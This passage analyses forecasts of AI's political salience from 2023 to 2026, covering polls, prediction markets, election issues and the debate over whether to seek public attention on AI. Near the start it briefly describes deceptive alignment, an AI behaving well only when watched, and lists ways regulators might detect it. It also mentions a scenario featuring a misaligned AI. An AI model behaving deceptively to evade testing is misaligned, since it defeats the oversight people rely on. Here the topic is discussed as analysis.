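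Barnett did put a number on his view. Habryka had told him that he still didn't expect governments to adopt any system of tests "robust to deceptive alignment", meaning tests that would catch an AI that behaves well only because it knows it is being watched. Barnett disagreed, and gave a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. As examples of such requirements he listed:

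- testing the model rigorously in a simulation
- altering its internal weights so that it is in effect drunk, and then interrogating it
- having a separate "lie detector" model judge its answers
- searching its internal workings for hidden motives
- making many slightly different copies, in the hope that an honest one exposes the others

He wrote a question with these conditions for the prediction site Manifold, so the forecast can be checked, though people could disagree about what counts as "sensible". It is also a forecast about policy, which is more demanding than one about attention. Over the 11 years from the start of 2024, a 60% chance means about 8% a year, and a 90% chance means about 19%. If three years pass without such rules and the yearly chance stays the same, the forecast should fall to between 49% and 81%.

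He therefore advised that if substantial regulation was coming anyway, people worried about AI should spend less effort on making it happen and more on making it good. He was afraid of hasty laws. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties, made it illegal to get around copy protection even for people who weren't infringing copyright. Some critics say this discouraged cryptography research worldwide. Karnofsky had a similar worry in 2016, but concluded from it that publicity should wait.

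A commenter called JWS strongly agreed and suggested where the assumption had come from. JWS caricatured the Bay Area scene, and then apologised for doing so, as full of technology-loving libertarians who expected governments to do nothing useful and had learned from an old LessWrong slogan that politics ruins clear thinking. Barnett replied that he broadly shared those leanings but had never understood how they led to the assumption, since governments generally do regulate scary new technologies. He argued that a libertarian should expect them to regulate badly rather than not at all.

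### Had the pessimists been wrong?

Yudkowsky's defenders can say that he had ruled out only an alarm that everyone accepted, a narrower claim than Barnett made it sound. By that standard no alarm had rung in 2023, because many AI researchers still thought the danger was remote, and some well-known ones publicly insisted that it was.

The events of 2023 fit the essay's narrow claim but contradicted the prediction that most readers took from it. In Grace's summary of the essay's model, people without an alarm hide their fear behind professed uncertainty, and this continues "fairly uniformly until AGI". Hundreds of researchers and executives stopped hiding their fear within about ten weeks, between the pause letter and the extinction statement.

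One commenter who had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021 concluded that the essay's basic idea was false, because some developments had alarmed quite a few people and changed the situation. The commenter also decided to trust Yudkowsky's rhetoric about how the world works less when he hadn't backed it with a clear model. Someone else thought there had been a fire alarm but could imagine it failing. In that scenario, concern might last about a year, and when dangerous AI arrived two to four years later, people would dismiss the subject as a stale problem from 2023.

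The OpenAI employee went further, writing that "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT and that the employee and others had told them so at the time. The commenter who had changed their mind about fire alarms wasn't ready to concede this. They thought it was too early to know how much pessimism was right, and that catastrophically counterproductive interventions still seemed pretty likely within a few years.

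Barnett and the commenter were partly talking about different things. The commenter's earlier pessimism came from not knowing of any policy that would help, and from watching effective altruists seek positions of influence without knowing what they would do with them. It did not depend on governments ignoring AI, so a year of hearings did not resolve it. Neither did the legislative record, since Congress passed only one AI-related bill in 2023. The executive order that Barnett cited as a clear sign lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it.

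Pessimists who thought politicians wouldn't notice AI until the end were wrong. Others thought politicians would notice and then fail, and nothing that had happened by November 2023 disproved that forecast.

### Could attention have come too early?

In mid-2023, a member of the field warned on the Effective Altruism Forum that the campaign to raise awareness might have been "too successful too soon". The writer thought AI that could threaten human existence was probably more than ten years away, perhaps 15 to 40, while the public was hearing that the threat was very urgent.

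In the author's scenario, it is 2028 and humanity has survived. People have enjoyed the benefits of AI and tolerated its ordinary harms. "That whole 2023 furore" now looks silly, much as the warnings in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the exhaustion of the world's resources, came to look silly to many people. The politicians who risked their reputations on the issue are embarrassed. When the real danger begins, these politicians are harder to convince than they would have been without the earlier warnings.

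The author didn't think raising the alarm had been wrong, and accepted that early support might turn out to be necessary. The author advised the field to say openly that the dangerous systems could be more than a decade away, to avoid gloating over a debate it might lose again within five years, and to work with the AI ethics researchers, whose predictions of discrimination and other everyday harms would probably look right by then. Proposals such as outside testing of models, licensing and liability appealed to both groups anyway.

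One reader replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033 and people would expect more, so nobody would say that the warnings of 2023 had been false alarms. The author called this a strong counterargument. Another reader disagreed. If people use AI every day and it seems harmless, they will say that the doomers nearly held up something wonderful. If it does cause trouble, they may turn against it over jobs and misinformation, which could restrict products without making the most powerful systems safer.

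They disagreed about whether people judge a warning by how powerful the technology becomes or by how much harm it does. Someone who heard in 2023 that AI could end humanity, and who finds in 2028 that it writes most of the world's software but has hurt nobody they know, could reasonably conclude either that the warning was credible or that it was exaggerated.

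## 2024 to 2026: forecasts of AI as a voting issue and their results

In February 2023, while grading his predictions from 2018, Alexander made one of the first forecasts specifically about AI's place in politics. He gave a 20% chance that AI would be a bigger political issue than abortion at the start of 2028, a 20% chance that the two would be equally big, and a 60% chance that AI would be smaller.

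He didn't think AI had to transform the economy first. In the same list, he gave only a 15% chance that AI would visibly move a major economic indicator, such as GDP or unemployment. Even if AI matched abortion as a political issue in all those cases, at least 25 of his 40 percentage points would have to come from futures in which AI had not visibly moved such an indicator. He also expected a stronger movement to restrict AI, and some bills that claimed to regulate it but did nothing. He thought people worried about extinction would face awkward decisions about whether to ally with communists and others he would usually dislike.

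AI has already matched abortion on Gallup's most-important-problem question, which recorded 1% for abortion and 1% for "Advancement of computers/technology" in both August and September 2026. But few people would call them equally big political issues, since abortion has divided the two parties for decades and decides how some people vote. Alexander didn't say how he would measure the size of an issue, so he will probably have to grade this forecast using his own judgment, as he did the last one.

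### The 2024 election

AI played very little part in the 2024 presidential election, although one participant in the 2023 LessWrong thread had predicted that a candidate would "almost certainly" seize on it. In September 2024, Gallup (2024) asked registered voters how important the candidates' positions on 22 issues would be to their vote, and 52% called the economy extremely important. The list included trade and transgender rights but not AI.

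Starting in May 2023, Metaculus users forecast whether both candidates would discuss AI in the presidential debates. Kamala Harris mentioned it once in her only debate with Trump, as a race the United States should win, and Trump didn't discuss it. From September to December 2024, an average of about 0.4% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's main problem.

### A number to forecast

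That figure became the starting point for the first large forecast of AI's priority among voters. From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to predict how AI would develop in 2025 (*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025)). One of the survey's 11 questions asked what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's main problem at the end of 2025. The answer would be the average of Gallup's last four monthly results, according to a copy of the question on the prediction site Manifold (*What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*).

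In the survey, the same people forecast capability, revenue and salience for the same date, so the results show which of these they predicted most accurately. This table gives some of the results reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
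| Score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the main problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted most of the benchmarks well, though their FrontierMath result looks slightly better than it should because OpenAI announced a model that scored about 24% while the survey was still open. They greatly underestimated revenue. They also greatly overestimated salience, expecting the share of Americans naming technology to grow about fivefold when it grew by about two-thirds.

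Even that growth may not be real. In a poll of about 1,000 people, the difference between 0.38% and 0.625% is two or three people. The 0.625% figure is also less precise than it looks, because Gallup's table doesn't give exact figures below half a percent. Counting three such months as 0.5% and a fourth as 1% would give exactly 0.625%.

Some of the people who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and growing concern about AI safety to sharply increase public attention to AI. Epoch AI suspects that most of the others picked a round number. About three-quarters of the forecasters saw more than a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. People who believe that may find it hard to imagine how rarely others think of AI when polled.

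Other forecasting crowds came closer to the result. The latest estimate on the Metaculus question *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* was 1.15%. Early on, Manifold users gave a 51% chance that the figure would be above 1% and an 18% chance that it would fall in the range that contained the result.

Some of the people who expected the fastest AI progress also did well at forecasting AI's public salience. Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, came 41st out of 413 in the survey, and two of his colleagues came 10th and 16th. They did particularly well on the public salience question, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

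*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo published with several co-authors in April 2025, may help explain this. In it, AI companies automate much of their own research while the public's knowledge lags months behind. In October 2027 a newspaper reports on a leaked memo about a misaligned AI, and 20% of Americans then name AI as the country's most important problem. A forecaster who expected the public to notice that late would have no reason to predict a jump in 2025.

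### Forecasts for 2026 and 2028

Cotra, whose 2020 report estimated when transformative AI would arrive, came third in the AI Digest survey but also overestimated AI's salience. Her median forecast for Gallup's question in December 2026 was 2%, with a 20% chance of 1% or less and a 20% chance of 7% or more. The September figure was 1%, at the bottom of that range. She made a much bolder forecast for revenue, which she expected to rise from $30.5 billion to $110 billion within the year.

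She called Gallup's question "a bit of an awkward metric" and would rather have forecast AI's rank among issues. Gallup's results support her criticism. In September 2026, education, crime and unemployment were also at 1%, though few people would say American politicians ignore them. Health care was at 3%, yet a month later half of registered voters said it was extremely important to their vote.

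Forecasts for 2028 are much higher. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) covers Gallup's figure for January 2028. The estimate fell from 19.3% in August 2025, two months after the question opened, to 11.7% by July 2026. Users pointed out that all technology issues together had stayed below half a percent for three years.

The September 2026 figure would have to rise almost twelvefold in 16 months to reach 11.7%. A rise of this kind is possible, since mentions of guns jumped within a month in 2023, but those mentions soon fell back. For mentions of AI to be high in one particular month of 2028, either something has to happen just before that month or the concern has to last.

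In April 2025, Manifold's users gave a 51% chance that AI would rank at least as high as abortion on Gallup's question in 2028, according to a related question listed under *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2025, according to Gallup?*. Alexander made the same comparison without a proper measure, and gave a 40% chance to "bigger" or "equal". In December 2025, Manifold's users gave a 50% chance that AI would be a top-three issue for voters in 2028, according to *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?*. The third most common answer to Gallup in September 2026, the economy in general, was at 11%. If the other answers stayed the same, Metaculus's estimate would put AI just inside the top three, so the Manifold and Metaculus forecasts roughly agree.

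These forecasts for 2028 all expect AI's priority among voters to rise sharply in the next one or two years, after almost no change in the past four. They may be right, because AI is improving quickly and a presidential campaign gives politicians a reason to look for new subjects. But respondents to the AI Digest survey made the same kind of prediction for 2025, and the Metaculus estimate has already fallen by 40%.

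### Jobs, data centres, children and money

Attention grew in 2025 and 2026, mostly to everyday harms. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation", in the United States and elsewhere, stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Nobody debating warning shots in 2020 had proposed a harm of this kind, which required no AI more capable than those millions of people were already using.

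The same researchers tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group.

The share of US workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose seven percentage points in a year, to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Most workers therefore still don't expect to lose their job this way, which may be one reason so few name AI as the country's main problem.

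Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, gave people something local to oppose. Just before the midterms, a poll found that 72% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their community (EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026)). Residents can object to a data centre at a town meeting without having an opinion about superintelligence.

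The industry also put money into elections. Venture capitalists and AI executives fund Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The network has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Spending on that scale can make candidates think hard about AI even if their voters give it little thought.

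On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about the existential risks of AI. The attack had no visible effect on the priority voters gave to AI. Gallup's figure for technology was 1% in April and below half a percent in May, June and July.

### Public concern in 2026

In October 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

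In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, and all five supported the title. A Quinnipiac University poll that September found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Monmouth had found 55% in January 2023, but its question was worded differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

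Cotra forecast that at the end of 2026, optimists about AI would outnumber pessimists by four percentage points. She based this on a poll by the Democratic analyst David Shor that had surprised her. Her forecast applied only to a similar poll, so the five surveys don't prove it wrong, but they show how much the results depend on the question asked.

Another prediction that has done badly so far came from a LessWrong commenter, who predicted after the 2024 elections that the two parties would split over AI, with Republicans favouring faster progress and Democrats favouring safety. Politicians in Washington have moved some way in that direction since the Trump administration reversed federal AI policy in 2025, but the majorities AP-NORC found in both parties are evidence against such a split among the public. The same commenter expected between 10% and 50% of the public to want a ban on AI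 at any cost, a range so wide that the forecast was unlikely to be wrong.

### The 2026 midterms

In spring 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to predict which three issues would be "MOST important to Americans" when they voted in November. AI and data centres were chosen by 6%, with almost no difference between the parties, while 93% chose the cost of living and 37% chose health care.

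The 6% figure shows what the people who advise members of Congress believed, and an adviser who thinks voters don't care about AI has little reason to put it in a speech. The figure isn't a probability, since all the staff may have thought AI would matter somewhat.

The staff were right. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the war with Iran as voters' top priorities. Half of registered voters called the economy extremely important, and half said the same of health care (Khatib, 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices*). The economy was the top issue for voters overall in Pew's October survey (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). AP-NORC's respondents put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes. Democrats won control of Congress, and in late November The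 Economist/YouGov (2026) asked Americans why.

In 2025, the yearly *State of AI Report* made the narrower forecast that opposition to data centres would take the country "by storm" and sway certain races in 2026. Before the election, the *State of AI Report* (2026) graded this as partly right, because data centres had become a campaign issue and critics of them had won primaries. National polls can't settle the forecast, because an issue that hardly registers nationally can still decide a race in a county where a developer wants to build. Scoring it requires comparing places with and without planned data centres, and allowing for the national swing to the Democrats.

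### What people in 2003 might have expected

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, one participant imagined someone predicting in 2003 that politicians would be willing to discuss many radical policies by the time AI could pass the Turing test, do well in PhD-level exams in every field, persuade people better than any human and find unknown security flaws. The participant thought a 2003 audience would have found this obviously true. By 2025 AI could do all of these things, but the law still regulated selling a sandwich more strictly than training the most powerful AI.

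The writer thought this had happened partly because people get used to each new ability within days. Alexander had made a similar prediction in 2018, that people would dismiss every achievement as a trick. If both are right, the capability-tied model has a basic flaw, because it depends on people comparing AI with a fixed standard, such as human ability, and they may only compare it with the AI of a month earlier.

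Nobody asked an audience in 2003, so the thought experiment rests on a guess about what people would have said. It also concerns policy more than attention. By the time it was proposed, heads of government had held a summit on AI, which would have impressed most people in 2003, but strict regulation had not followed.

The writer's opponent in the discussion expected new policies to become possible as awareness of the risk grew. The writer had cited weak policies on climate change and dangerous virus research as signs that awareness isn't enough. The opponent replied that a few failures prove little without knowing how often policies fail in general, and that even a 10% chance of success would be worth a try.

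### Leicht's case against seeking salience

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects AI to become a salient issue for voters, but thinks the result will depend more on the rest of politics than on AI. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues against campaigners' usual assumption that once voters care about AI, politicians will act on what voters want and policy will improve.

His first reason is that AI's effects are hard to trace. The benefits of faster growth and drug discovery reach people slowly, with nothing to identify AI as the cause, while lay-offs are easy to see and to blame on AI, correctly or not. The dangers he worries about most, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, may give little warning. Voters can therefore know that AI is important but be badly mistaken about its effects.

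His second reason is that politicians fit a new issue into the argument they are already making. Senator Bernie Sanders has spent his career attacking large corporations, so he treats AI as another case of corporate power. Senator Josh Hawley attacks big technology companies, so he criticizes AI laboratories too. How much politicians do about AI then depends on whether it supports their main argument and on how angry voters already are about the economy. These factors have little to do with how dangerous AI is, and people who work on AI policy cannot control them.

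Leicht concludes that drawing public attention to AI makes policy outcomes more variable. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm badly written laws do. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful bill worth 100 units has a 10% chance of passing quietly, for an expected value of 10. Publicity raises the chance that some bill passes to 40%, but only 30% of such bills get the details right. If the badly written ones do nothing, publicity is worth 12 units (0.4 × 0.3 × 100), slightly more than quiet work, but if each does 30 units of harm, it is worth only 3.6 (12 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 30).

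The argument depends on how harmful an imprecise law would be, and Leicht's answer varies by subject. For some issues he recommends "riding the dragon", which means accepting salience and preparing for it. He argues, for example, that large-scale redistribution after job losses could never pass without public pressure, so advocates should work out now what a populist politician could sensibly propose, such as higher corporate taxes in general instead of a special tax on AI use. He also thinks salience works well for blocking policies. Opponents of federal moratoriums on state AI laws ranged from Nashville musicians to people worried about extinction, and they could win without agreeing on an alternative.

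Leicht wants to avoid political salience for safety rules on the most advanced AI and for international treaties. He thinks heavy-handed rules in these areas could do more harm than good, for instance by pushing companies to use their best models only internally. His example is a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both of whom safety advocates had helped to interest in the subject. He considers the bill so incoherent that even its would-be supporters defend it only as a way to send a message.

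Leicht also thinks people can delay AI's rise as a political issue. Politicians often lead public attention, and it isn't hard to persuade them to talk about the second-biggest issue instead, especially for groups with money to spend on campaigns. If he is right, anyone forecasting AI's salience in 2028 has to forecast the strategies of a few dozen organisations, including some that the forecasters belong to.

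He admits that delaying the public's say on AI troubles him, but argues that elected representatives are entitled to try to find a solution first, at least until the next presidential election, when voters can judge what they did. He answers the objection that companies will block any quiet compromise by saying that this would be foolish of them, since it would leave their opponents no option but to rouse the public. He wants advocates to threaten to do so and companies to take the threat seriously.

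### The case for mobilising the public

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that quiet politics favours their opponents, because in the United States of 2025 it left decisions to a powerful technology lobby and an administration friendly to it. They cite the civil rights, climate and gun rights movements as cases in which campaigners put an issue on the agenda by raising its salience. All three movements became famous, so they don't show how often such campaigns fail.

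Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the groups that take part will shape the law. On this view, Leicht's low-salience option may not exist for long. Sanders, influencers and data centre opponents were already talking about AI, and staying quiet would leave the subject to them. McCoy also thinks safety advocates can never match the industry's money and need allies with power of their own.

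John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, accepts that campaigners will have to "take side roads to get to the destination" by working with parents, people worried about their jobs, and people who live near data centres. Leicht worries that such a coalition would drop extinction risk, because people who join over data centres will want a law about data centres. Transformer replies that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so the coalition could do the issue little harm.

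The message tests give some support to both sides. They suggest that a mass movement about AI is possible, but that people would join it over issues other than extinction. Polls can't show whether legislators would then add strong rules for the most advanced models to a bill about jobs or children, because that depends on bargaining in Congress.

Both sides' arguments also depend on timing. If voters will rank AI among their top three issues by 2028, which Manifold's users gave about even odds, the quiet period Leicht describes is nearly over and both camps should be drafting bills. If AI still polls at 1%, campaigners will have spent years trying to raise that figure with little effect, and most of what happened will have been decided in the committees and private meetings Leicht describes.
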